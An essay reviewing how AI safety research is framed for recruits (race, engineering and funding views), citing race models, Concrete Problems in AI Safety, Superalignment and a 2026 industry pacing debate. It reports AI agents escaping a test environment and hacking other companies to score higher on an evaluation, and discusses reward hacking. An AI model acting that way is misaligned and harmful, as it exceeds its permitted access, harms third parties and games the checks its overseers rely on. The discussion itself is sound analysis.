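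If nobody knows any capability, even their own, every team chooses s = μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1. A team's precautions do it good only when it wins, which happens one time in n. The speed they cost doesn't fall as teams join, so each team takes fewer precautions. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(1 + e(n − 1)), again up to 1. Setting μ at 1 and drawing capabilities evenly between 0 and 1 gives these average chances of disaster:

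| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Adding teams raises the danger in every column, partly because the gap between the best two tends to shrink as the number of teams grows. Information is dangerous because a team that has it knows exactly how much safety it must give up to win, while a team that knows nothing only slightly improves its chance of winning by making a small cut in safety. But when enmity is 0.5, teams that know every team's capability are a little safer than teams that know only their own, since a team with a big lead can see that it has time to be careful.

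These results depend on the strong assumptions that there is only one prize, every precaution slows a team down, and teams choose once and can't make binding agreements. If customers pay more for reliable systems, or if the runner-up also does well, teams have less reason to skip precautions. A larger μ, meaning that skill counts for more than risk-taking, also makes the race safer because leads are bigger.

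In this model, race talk could increase the danger by raising enmity or by persuading the leader that its rivals are closer than they are. With enmity of 0.5 and a true lead of 0.3, a well-informed leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. If alarming talk convinces it that the lead is only 0.1, it chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster doubles from 40 to 80 percent even though the true lead hasn't changed.

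The model doesn't include safety researchers, but adding them strengthens the case for recruiting them during a race. Suppose each unit of safety reduces speed by k units, where the original model has k = 1. The leader then chooses a safety level of Δ/(ke). If researchers find ways to halve the speed lost to precautions, a leader with a lead (Δ) of 0.2 and enmity (e) of 0.5 raises its safety level from 0.4 to 0.8. Someone who thinks the race will continue whatever she does therefore has a good reason to work on safeguards that slow development less.

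### Rushed science

Scientists already compete to publish first, so economists can check whether racing makes their work worse. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A scientist with unfinished results can publish now or keep improving them. She should publish now if another month would make the work 3 percent more valuable but carry a 5 percent chance that someone else publishes first and takes most of the credit. Important proteins attract more competitors, so Hill and Stein predicted that scientists would rush the most important work and do it worst.

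Hill and Stein tested this with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where researchers deposit the protein structures they have solved. The archive suits the question because it records objective measures of each structure's quality, whereas a study of history or philosophy would have to rely on citations, which also reflect how interesting the subject is. They estimated how promising each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure, then compared this with the competition for the protein, the time researchers took and the quality of the result. More promising proteins drew more competition, and researchers solved their structures faster and to a lower standard.

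Hill and Stein tested whether important proteins are simply harder to study by looking separately at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first. Among these scientists, the relationships between a protein's promise, the speed of the work and its quality were weaker, which suggests that difficulty alone doesn't explain the poor work on important proteins. Hill and Stein estimate that bringing the poor structures up to standard would cost between 1.5 and 8.8 billion dollars, counting from the archive's founding in 1971.

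This is good evidence that races for credit reduce quality, but it may not apply fully to AI safety researchers. Hill and Stein measured the effect of actual differences in competition among biologists, not the effect of telling them they were in a race. Their finding applies most directly to safety researchers who fear that another group will publish the same result first. Someone racing against AI progress loses nothing if an ally solves the problem first. She may still hurry because of the deadline, but the study doesn't show how much that pressure would affect her work.

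It also gives little support to the claim that rivalry attracts recruits. Competitors chose the same proteins because those proteins were promising, and many would presumably have preferred to have no rivals.

Teams that lost these races did better than the model of AI teams assumes. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a structure were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish their work, though winners got more attention. If AI developers who come second also lose little, they have less reason to cut corners than Armstrong and colleagues suppose. Structural biology also shows that employers can reduce rushing by rewarding something other than coming first. A safety institute could do this by paying staff to check other people's results.

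### Naming a race and starting one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, object to describing AI development as a race. They distinguish the risks of an actual race from those of the story that one is under way. A real race gives developers an incentive to cut corners on safety. The story can do harm even if it starts out false, because a government that believes the story will invest, keep secrets and refuse to cooperate, and other governments will then have real actions to respond to. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, makes the same complaint about *Situational Awareness*, arguing that Aschenbrenner's account of national rivalry makes the dangerous world he describes more likely.

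The people who say there is an AI race may also profit from the claim. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings, often to argue against regulation. Their interest in the claim doesn't make it false. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind much of that article, so the article is not independent support for his earlier paper.

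The obvious argument for presenting AI development as a race is that some races are real, and people who pretend otherwise will plan badly. An American safety researcher who ignores Chinese developers could spend years on a safeguard that only American companies will use. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves noted that companies were competing for a limited pool of talented researchers. This argument justifies accurate statements about who is ahead and by how much, but not the claim that every month counts, unless that is also accurate.

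Recent estimates give some reason to doubt that. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six or seven months behind American ones, and suggests that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. On that view, an American slowdown would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. The article acknowledges that America would still lose a chunk of its lead under some kinds of slowdown.

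In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that better estimates will settle the matter. She asked people in Washington how large a lead would let America relax, and none had a clear answer. If no lead is large enough, the race between states never ends, and a safety researcher who joined to help win it will always be told that it is too early for caution.

### The dispute over pacing in 2026

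In 2026 many people inside the leading companies began to question the race in public. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by carrying on.

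A week later, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by early August, including those of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had left the company. The signatories wanted a way out of the prisoner's dilemma, which is a milder request than an immediate slowdown. Because they chose to sign, their signatures don't show what the average employee thinks, but they do show that hundreds of people can work in a race without accepting that winning it comes first.

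In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying that companies must improve their models more slowly. He argued that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and he feared that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states.

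He had opposed a slowdown in 2023 because he didn't think researchers could have done much with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so studying their alignment was like studying bacteria to learn human psychology. He argued that another year or two of work on existing models could now greatly reduce the risk. This argument supports recruiting safety researchers as well as slowing down, since the extra time helps only if people use it for safety research.

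Altman agreed and promised to admit outside evaluators too, while Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Governments were less receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Each government treated a safety proposal as a move in the race between states. Amodei had given them some reason to, because he also wrote that democracies should keep their lead as large as possible and could slow down only as much as that lead allowed.

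Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares, so its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the wrong person to set the pace. If today's leading companies agreed to slow down, that could protect their position. This risk is a reason to let outsiders set and enforce the limits, which Amodei's plan partly does, but it doesn't show that the limits are unnecessary.

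On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that six weeks is a substantial sacrifice in a race where the American leaders are seldom more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later ones.

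OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on superintelligence the same day. Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they wanted a market in which many companies succeed "rather than a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner", according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They were rejecting the single prize that makes the race so dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

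OpenAI also complained that it had to make safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", and that it would now publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In the race model, revealing capabilities to rivals can make a race more dangerous. Publishing would be safer if it helped the companies enforce a shared limit, which the teams in the race model have no way to do. Without one, rivals could use the figures mainly to work out how far behind they are.

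The slowdown may already have moved some researchers into safety. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post, who had read the November essay closely, said Anthropic was transferring a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. They had already joined a company near the front of the race, so it could reassign them without recruiting them again.

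## The case for presenting it as ordinary engineering

Safety research needs many of the same skills as capabilities research, so a company can move researchers from capabilities to safety. People who favour the engineering frame start from that overlap. They say that a system that does something harmful its designers never wanted doesn't work properly, so preventing such failures is part of building it. Any competent engineer can then contribute without first deciding how likely AI is to end human life, which makes joining the field more attractive to people who dislike talk of catastrophe.

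### Safety as part of the job

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, has used bridges to argue for treating safety as an ordinary part of AI engineering. Civil engineers talk about building "bridges" rather than "bridges that don't fall down", because everyone assumes that a bridge should stay up. He has said much the same about nuclear fusion, whose researchers treat containing the reaction as part of their subject.

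In a 2015 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, Russell imagined a household robot that finds the fridge empty and the children hungry, and cooks the cat. He thought companies had a huge economic incentive to prevent this, since one or two such incidents would stop people buying robots. He had recently drafted an open letter asking researchers to make AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more powerful. Thousands of people signed it, and within about three months some 300 research groups had applied for grants for such work. Elon Musk had put up money for the grants, so the letter's wording can't explain the whole response.

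Russell was open about his larger worry in the same interview. He retold the paperclip maximiser story and said human-level AI might be the biggest event in human history. He used the engineering frame to describe what researchers should do and something closer to the mission frame to explain why it mattered.

His argument about incentives works best for faults that customers notice. The cat's owner will complain at once, but a company loses less from a fault that appears rarely or harms someone who didn't buy the product. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Boeing, which it says made unsafe design choices in its 737 MAX to keep pace with competitors. Two crashes within five months killed 346 people. This happened even though aircraft designers have treated safety as part of their job for generations, so persuading AI engineers to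 do the same wouldn't guarantee them the time or authority to act on it.

### Turning a worry into a research problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) turned this view into a research agenda. Dario Amodei, the paper's first author, was then at Google. The agenda sorts accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that designers didn't intend, by what went wrong in the design. The designers may have given the system the wrong objective. They may know the right objective but find it impractical to check the system's behaviour against it often. Or the system may have learned from too little data or the wrong data. The paper illustrates the five resulting problems with a robot that cleans offices.

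| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it can't see any mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone because people can't check every decision |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Clean a factory with habits that were safe only in an office |

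A general worry about side effects can be made specific enough to test. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for moving a box and loses a point for each second it takes. The direct route takes four seconds and breaks a vase, while the careful route takes five. The robot earns 6 points for the direct route and 5 for the careful one, so it breaks the vase. If its designers subtract 3 points for a broken vase, the direct route earns only 3 and the robot takes the careful one.

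Designers can't list everything a robot might break, so they could penalise the robot for any change from how the room looked at the start. But then the robot has an incentive to stop people from moving their own chairs. The designers could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is dangerous when the robot is already carrying a heavy box. Each of these failures suggests another experiment, so a researcher can make progress with the methods, money and time at hand. A graduate student could run one of these experiments without having any opinion about human extinction.

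Amodei and colleagues chose this approach because they thought that discussing accidents in terms of superintelligence could lead to imprecise speculation. They contrasted their experiments with the more philosophical research at institutes such as MIRI. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the agenda, Olah (2016) described the five problems as "minor issues today" that would be important for future systems. At least one of them is no longer minor. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked into other companies to try to score higher on an evaluation, which closely resembles reward hacking.

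Five years after the first agenda, Hendrycks and colleagues, two of whom had co-written it, proposed another. They divided the field into robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual events), monitoring (noticing hazards and hidden faults), alignment (building models that pursue human values, which are hard to specify) and systemic safety (using machine learning to protect the systems around a model, for example from cyberattacks).

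They disagreed with a simple version of the bridge comparison because they didn't think existing engineering practice would be enough. Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions, so a colleague can usually find and correct a faulty part. Training instead encodes a neural network's behaviour in a mass of numbers that nobody can read, and a short patch can't remove all its errors.

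They also gave a reason to start early that doesn't depend on a rival or a deadline. According to a report for the US Department of Defense, engineers make about three-quarters of the most critical decisions about a system's safety early in its development. The internet's designers built an academic tool without planning for security, and decades of patches haven't made up for that. People also need time to find mistakes in safety methods. For example, mathematicians took eleven years to find the flaw in Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem.

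### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, and gave it four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It called the task fundamentally a machine-learning problem and said machine-learning experts would be critical to solving it, even if they had never worked on alignment. Later that year OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for outside research.

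The announcement also said that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. So, like much recruiting material, it presented the work as both engineering and a mission with a deadline.

The team's best-known experiment shows what OpenAI meant by a machine-learning problem. Nobody could yet study people supervising a superhuman model, so the researchers had a weak model supervise a stronger one. They trained GPT-4 on labels, many of them wrong, from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 did better than the weak model but not as well as when it learned from correct labels. Researchers could try to close that gap before superintelligence existed, although nobody knows how closely the weak model resembles a human supervisor.

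Leike and Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its members to other groups. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised computing power. This is a problem for the claim that companies will fund safety once they see it as part of making their products work. It isn't good evidence against the engineering frame as a way to recruit, since the team had hired people and published results. Moving safety researchers into product teams helps only if their managers give them time for safety, though someone who takes the bridge comparison literally might welcome the reorganisation because construction firms don't keep a separate team to make sure bridges stay up.

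### Engineers and philosophers

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher who worked on both the 2016 and 2021 agendas, described two approaches to AI risk in his 2022 blog series *More Is Different for AI*. People who take the engineering approach study existing systems and look for faults that are already serious or likely to get worse. People who take the philosophical approach imagine far more capable systems and use thought experiments, such as the paperclip maximiser, to work out what could go wrong.

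Engineers and philosophers both worry about systems that pursue the wrong objective. Engineers might cite social media feeds that promote whatever holds people's attention, while philosophers are more likely to argue from what any very capable system would do to reach its goal. Philosophers are also more confident that the problem could threaten humanity's survival. The two groups disagree more about models that fail on unfamiliar inputs. Engineers consider this a major problem, but philosophers may expect it to fade as models improve.

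The disagreement is largely about whether lessons from today's systems will apply to later ones. Steinhardt pointed out that a large enough change in quantity can produce something new. For example, enough uranium packed densely together starts a nuclear reaction, which someone who had studied only small amounts would not expect. But he also thought that experimental findings about neural networks often hold for surprisingly different networks. He concluded that most machine-learning researchers underrate the philosophical approach and that many people worried about existential risk underrate experiments. If he is right, a field that recruited only people interested in present faults could have too few people looking for what will change.

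### What a review of 383 papers found

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) raise three objections to treating existential risk as the main subject of AI safety. Researchers who care about safety for other reasons may feel excluded, the public may come to think that AI safety deals only with extinction, and people who doubt predictions of extinction may resist safety measures that would be useful anyway.

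To find out what safety researchers study, the review searched two large databases of academic papers for work on AI with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. This search found 2,666 papers, and following citations from eleven influential papers added 117. The review excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety reason for the work, or applied only to a narrow use. It sorted the remaining 383 into eight types of risk, listed here from most to least common.

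| Type of risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | A model learns from wrongly labelled images |
| Lack of monitoring | Nobody can see how a model reaches its decisions |
| System misspecification | Designers misunderstand what the system is for |
| Lack of control enforcement | A system's goals differ from people's preferences |
| Unsafe exploration | A robot causes damage while learning by trial and error |
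| Adversarial attacks | Someone alters an input to make a model fail |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions change after training |
| Undesirable behaviour | A system modifies itself or resists correction |

The papers that directly discuss existential risk are in the last and smallest group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that most AI safety research continues older work on the safety of technology, such as aircraft and nuclear power. They recommend presenting it that way and expect this to bring in more people and money. They still consider existential risk a significant research subject.

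The ranking depends partly on where and how Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched. A search for "robust" will find many papers on noisy data, which statisticians studied long before anyone spoke of AI safety. The search closed on 1 November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. It covered mainly peer-reviewed work, so it missed most of the research that companies publish themselves, as well as forums such as LessWrong, where many people worried about extinction post their results. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these gaps. A review of the forums would probably have ranked the risks very differently.

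The review gives good evidence that plenty of safety research doesn't depend on a belief in existential risk, but it doesn't show that talk of existential risk drove anyone away. The number of papers grew after 2016, while that talk was spreading. It might have grown faster otherwise, but we can't tell from the review. A better test would be to give machine-learning researchers different readings about AI risk and compare their reactions, as some field-builders have done.

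### Recruits who would rather build

If safety is presented as part of making AI work, some recruits will see little difference between safety and capabilities research, and may take whichever job pays more. Amodei and colleagues wrote that solving the safety problems they described would help people develop more useful AI systems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has done this. People compare a model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the technique to teach systems goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which intensified the race between companies. A fellowship that teaches this technique prepares its graduates for either kind of job.

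Many training programmes try to limit this problem by screening applicants for motivation, asking why they want to work on AI safety and what they plan to do afterwards. Suppose an engineering advertisement attracts 1,000 applicants, of whom 300 would stay in safety. If 80 percent of those 300 pass an essay question and 40 percent of the others do, the programme is left with 240 people who would stay and 280 who wouldn't. The share who would stay rises from 30 to 46 percent. But if the others learn what to write and 70 percent of them pass, the share is only 33 percent, and the programme has still rejected 60 people who would have stayed.

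Screening also brings back the mission frame later in hiring. An engineer who answers an advertisement about reliable software may fail the interview because she doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe, even though the employer wrote the advertisement to attract people like her.

Supporters of the engineering frame can reply that employers should choose the task carefully and worry less about the person's beliefs. Someone who looks for hidden faults in models is doing safety research whatever she thinks about extinction. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest focusing on problems that are likely to get worse as models become more capable. This reply is convincing for employees whose managers decide what they work on, but weaker for a fellowship, whose graduates can use their training anywhere.

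### The pull of easier problems

In a 2024 essay, *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What To Do About It*, alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that most of the field was working on the wrong problems, like a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. By his account, newcomers arrive intending to solve the hard problem of aligning AI that is smarter than people, find it unpleasant to make no progress, and switch to something easier that gives results. Funders reward the results, so the easier research grows and attracts more newcomers. Wentworth wanted the field to recruit people with stronger technical skills, at about the level of a physics postdoc, who might make progress on the hard problem.

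The engineering frame could worsen this drift towards easier work, because it offers recruits problems they can make progress on. But Wentworth was describing a community that had recruited heavily with the mission frame, and many of its members cared a great deal about extinction. If he is right, a mission doesn't prevent the drift. His essay is also one researcher's judgement of which problems matter, and people who think present-day experiments are the best route to aligning later systems would call the same history progress.

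Advocates of presenting safety research as ordinary engineering have a good reason to like experiments on existing models. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that technical work is much easier to do and assess on systems that exist. A researcher who tests a safeguard on a real model can find out that it fails, whereas a mistaken argument about superintelligence may go uncorrected for years. But a safeguard can pass every test on today's models and still fail on stronger ones. Both sides could learn something by testing each new generation of models and recording which safeguards stop working.

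### Research that isn't engineering

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also worry that treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering leaves out important questions. Safety engineers identify hazards, estimate how likely each one is and look for ways to reduce the danger. Those methods aren't suited to questions such as whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power, what it would mean to align a machine with human values, and whether governments should license models that need a lot of computing power to train. A company that defined safety as engineering could claim to take it seriously while ignoring all three.

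Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe raise a related problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024). They matched three of the five problems from the 2016 agenda to real cases and found that the agenda's categories described some of what went wrong, but that a fuller explanation also had to cover the people and institutions around each system. An engineer who looks only for the wrong objective might not ask who decided to use the system or who could have stopped it.

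Harding and Kirk-Giannini would rather count any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety research. They argue that a field that ranks projects purely by how much harm they are likely to prevent will do better than one that first excludes some of them. That is almost true by definition if researchers can estimate this for each project. They often can't, and then favoring methods that give quick feedback may be a sensible rule of thumb, even though it excludes some good projects.

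A recruiter can advertise safety research as engineering without defining the whole field that way. An institute that needs people to test models can advertise for engineers and still hire a philosopher for other work. The risk that engineering comes to define the field is greater if those engineers later run the institute and judge every proposal by the standards of their own work.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini object just as strongly to defining the field by future catastrophes. Under that definition, if two teams ran similar experiments on the same models, only the team that mentioned future systems would count as doing safety research. In practice, that would favour people who already believed in the danger.

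### Is it honest?

Some people who present safety as ordinary engineering are mainly worried about extinction. In the preface to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020) said they knew of no technical agenda that discussed existential risk explicitly and at length. One reason they gave was that most work relevant to existential risk also helps with smaller problems, which researchers use to explain the work concretely. They called this "a feature, not a bug", because shared problems could lead people with different concerns to collaborate. But their own agenda discusses extinction openly and examines 29 research directions, including the harm each one might do.

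Explaining research through its present uses is honest if those uses are real. A speech-recognition company benefits from software that detects when its transcription is probably wrong, even if the researcher hopes the same method will one day help control a much more powerful system. The explanation becomes misleading if the present use is a pretext, or if the recruiter hides a purpose that would have led the recruit to refuse. Amodei and colleagues met this standard reasonably well. They cited the literature on superintelligence, said that the fundamental challenges would become more important as AI advanced, and admitted that the risk of larger accidents was harder to gauge.

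Saying nothing about the long-term purpose can also lead to worse research. Suppose an engineer has to stop a model from answering dangerous questions. One method blocks 95 percent of them but works only because the model is too weak to get around it. Another blocks 85 percent and doesn't depend on that weakness. If she thinks her job is to reduce this year's complaints, she should choose the first. If her employer wants safeguards for much stronger models, she should probably develop the second, but she can't know that this is the goal unless somebody tells her. Critch and Krueger warn that methods that work on present systems but fail on more powerful ones could create a false sense of security.

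Recruiters have less reason to separate fixing existing products from preventing extinction than they had in 2020, when Critch and Krueger could write that the AI systems then in use were too limited to pose an existential risk. An engineer who investigates why OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment is studying a fault in an existing product, and people who fear extinction also want the answer.

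## The case that framing matters less than money, mentors and workable problems

Sceptics think people enter a field when it offers paid jobs, supervisors who will train them and problems they can solve. They doubt the assumption, shared by advocates of the mission, race and engineering frames, that recruiters' descriptions of safety research have a large effect on who does it. In their view, most talk about purpose comes later, when researchers explain their careers to themselves and others.

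A sceptic can accept that researchers care about purpose. A biologist may sincerely want to cure cancer, but she would probably have wanted that in any decade. If her wish stays the same while grants and laboratory methods change, the grants and methods better explain why she changed subject. Cancer research is a useful case because biologists don't need persuading that curing cancer is good.

### How cancer researchers came to study genes

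In the late 1970s and early 1980s, many cancer researchers turned to molecular biology. The sociologist Joan Fujimura interviewed scientists, students and administrators and observed laboratories to find out why. In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), she attributes the change to a package of oncogene theory and recombinant DNA technology. The theory holds that certain normal genes can turn into genes that cause cancer, and the technology is a set of methods for cutting, copying and moving genes.

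The two parts were much more useful together, because laboratories needed the theory to choose which genes to examine and the methods to test the theory. With both, a researcher could describe his work to Fujimura as a series of obvious steps: identify a protein that helps turn normal cells into cancer cells, clone its gene, then sequence the gene. He said this might not solve the cancer problem but would give some information, and that he could always find money for sequencing.

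In Fujimura's terms, a problem is doable only if the techniques exist, the laboratory has the staff and equipment or can get them cheaply, and somebody wants the result.

Standard methods made many more problems doable. Separating pieces of DNA by length required "golden hands" at the centrifuge until better equipment made it routine. The chemist Walter Gilbert described a student with no sequencing experience who sequenced about 1,000 bases of DNA in seven months. By 1982 laboratories could buy a manual of recipes and order many of the materials by post. Machines soon did work that had been enough for a doctoral thesis.

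Funding grew quickly too. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, counted 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987. The NIH introduced the category only in 1983, so some of the increase may have come from relabelling. But its spending on genetic manipulation in cancer research, a broader category, also rose about twelvefold between 1977 and 1987.

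One graduate student had been studying the immune system when his professor told him, "There's the funding, go for it." He switched to an oncogene, reasoning that he could change later. Fujimura concluded that many newcomers cared most about building a career, and that curing cancer was only one of many considerations. She thought that by 1984 researchers were joining the field mainly because so many others already had.

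If AI safety works the same way, someone who wants more research on a problem should release models, code and tests that make it doable before worrying about the wording of an advertisement. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave readers both experiments and a plain description of safety, so it is hard to separate the influence of the two. If the experiments attracted people, advocates of the engineering frame may be giving the description too much credit. A researcher could test this by offering two groups the same experiments, one with an introduction about catastrophe and the other with an introduction about reliability.

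Fujimura's history also contains some evidence that framing matters. The biologists who developed the package promoted it hard, claiming that it could unify many lines of cancer research and might lead to a common cure. Some newcomers were attracted by the chance to work on human cancer. Vincent DeVita, who directed the National Cancer Institute, told Fujimura that congressmen would fall asleep if he explained molecular genetics, so he would point at one and say that they both had genes that could cause cancer. Congress paid for the grants that students followed. Framing may therefore have had little direct effect on students' choices but a large indirect effect through the people who controlled the money.

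Fujimura studied a successful movement without comparing it to a failed one. She also relied partly on scientists' own accounts of their motives. People can exaggerate practical motives as easily as noble ones, especially if their colleagues would find talk of curing cancer naive.

A senior researcher said that new professors need quick results to win grants, so they avoid the hardest fundamental problems. John Wentworth made much the same complaint about AI alignment. Researchers may therefore choose easier problems because of how science rewards them, whichever framing drew them to the field.

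### The price of a new topic

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses NIH data to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change what they study. The NIH gives most of its grants to projects that scientists propose themselves, but it also issues calls for research on narrow topics, such as brain tumours in children. It set aside roughly $2–3 million for each call Myers studied. Some scientists could answer a call by continuing their existing work, while others would have had to change direction.

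To measure the size of that change, Myers used software that compares the topics in two documents and gives more weight to rare ones. Two papers about dengue fever therefore count as more alike than two papers that share only a mention of cells. He compared the calls with scientists' earlier publications, producing 20.2 million scientist-call pairs, and checked which scientists applied. About one pair in 1,800 led to an application.

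In simplified form, he estimated

chance of applying = a + βs + γp − δn

where s is the similarity between the call and the scientist's earlier work, p is the money on offer, and n is the number of competitors she expects. The ratio β/γ gives the amount of extra money that would make up for losing one unit of similarity. Expected competition has to be in the equation because a generous call attracts more rivals, which makes the money look less attractive than it is. Myers estimated n from how closely other scientists' work matched the call.

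In one version of the estimate, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity (a standard deviation measures typical variation) raised the chance of applying by about 0.18 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in money raised it by about 0.04 points. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 percent for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

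Myers's main result is that scientists value one standard deviation of similarity to their previous work about as much as a fourfold increase in the grant money they can expect. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, one standard deviation is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and testing a vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV, which isn't a large change of subject. The abstract of an earlier version, which Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces, put the price of such a change at an extra $1 million a year.

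Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, also asked whether scientists who won these grants permanently changed direction. He compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more, and their work moved closer to the topic of the call, but both effects faded after four or five years.

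These findings support the sceptics' claim about workable problems more than their claim about money. Scientists mostly stayed near what they already knew how to do, even when the NIH offered them a lot of money to change topics. A field with limited funds might do better to recruit students, who have less expertise and equipment to abandon.

The results don't rule out an effect from framing. Myers's estimate of the cost of changing direction includes scientists' preferences as well as their equipment and training, and a message might change those preferences. If a small change of direction costs $1 million a year, a message with even a tenth of that effect would be worth about $100,000 a year for each scientist and cost almost nothing to send. Myers didn't vary the wording of the calls, so his study can't show whether any message is that persuasive. AI researchers may also need less money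 to change topic than biologists do.

Money has a fairly weak effect on output too. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) found that an NIH grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over five years, an increase of 7 percent. A likely reason is that many scientists who lose one grant find money elsewhere. Safety researchers have fewer funders to try, so a grant might make more difference to them. But a grant probably adds little research if another funder would have supported the same person anyway.

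### What people in the field remember

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has surveyed people in and around AI safety about what influenced their careers. Its first survey, in 2020, covered people doing or interested in work meant to benefit the long-term future. The organisation estimated that respondents typically spent about three hours answering. It ran a similar survey in 2023. Asya Bergal, a grantmaker there, says respondents included staff at AI companies and at technical and policy organisations, as well as promising people early in their careers.

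In one part of the 2023 survey, 329 people named the four most important influences on their careers without seeing a list of suggestions. Sixty percent named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. These are some of the individual results:

| Influence | People who named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
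| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

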